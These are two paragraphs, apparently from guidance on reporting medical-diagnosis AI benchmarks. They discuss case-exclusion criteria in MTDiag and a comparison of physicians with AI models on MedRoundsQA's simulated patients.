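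The description of the case source should list exclusions, because they determine which patients the score describes. MTDiag's emergency department cases leave out people who arrived by ambulance, reported pain above 8 out of 10 or needed immediate life-saving care, reasonably assuming that they wouldn't be typing to a chatbot. A high score on the remaining cases would be weak evidence of how an agent handles the most urgent ones.

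Benchmark developers who report a human comparison should state whether the physicians interviewed simulated patients or people in the patient's role. Mohamed and colleagues had three resident physicians interview MedRoundsQA's simulated patients on 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% correctly in about seven turns, while five AI models averaged 27% in about twelve. This shows that the models could have done much better with the same simulated patients, but testing how either group would do with real patients requires people in the patient's role.
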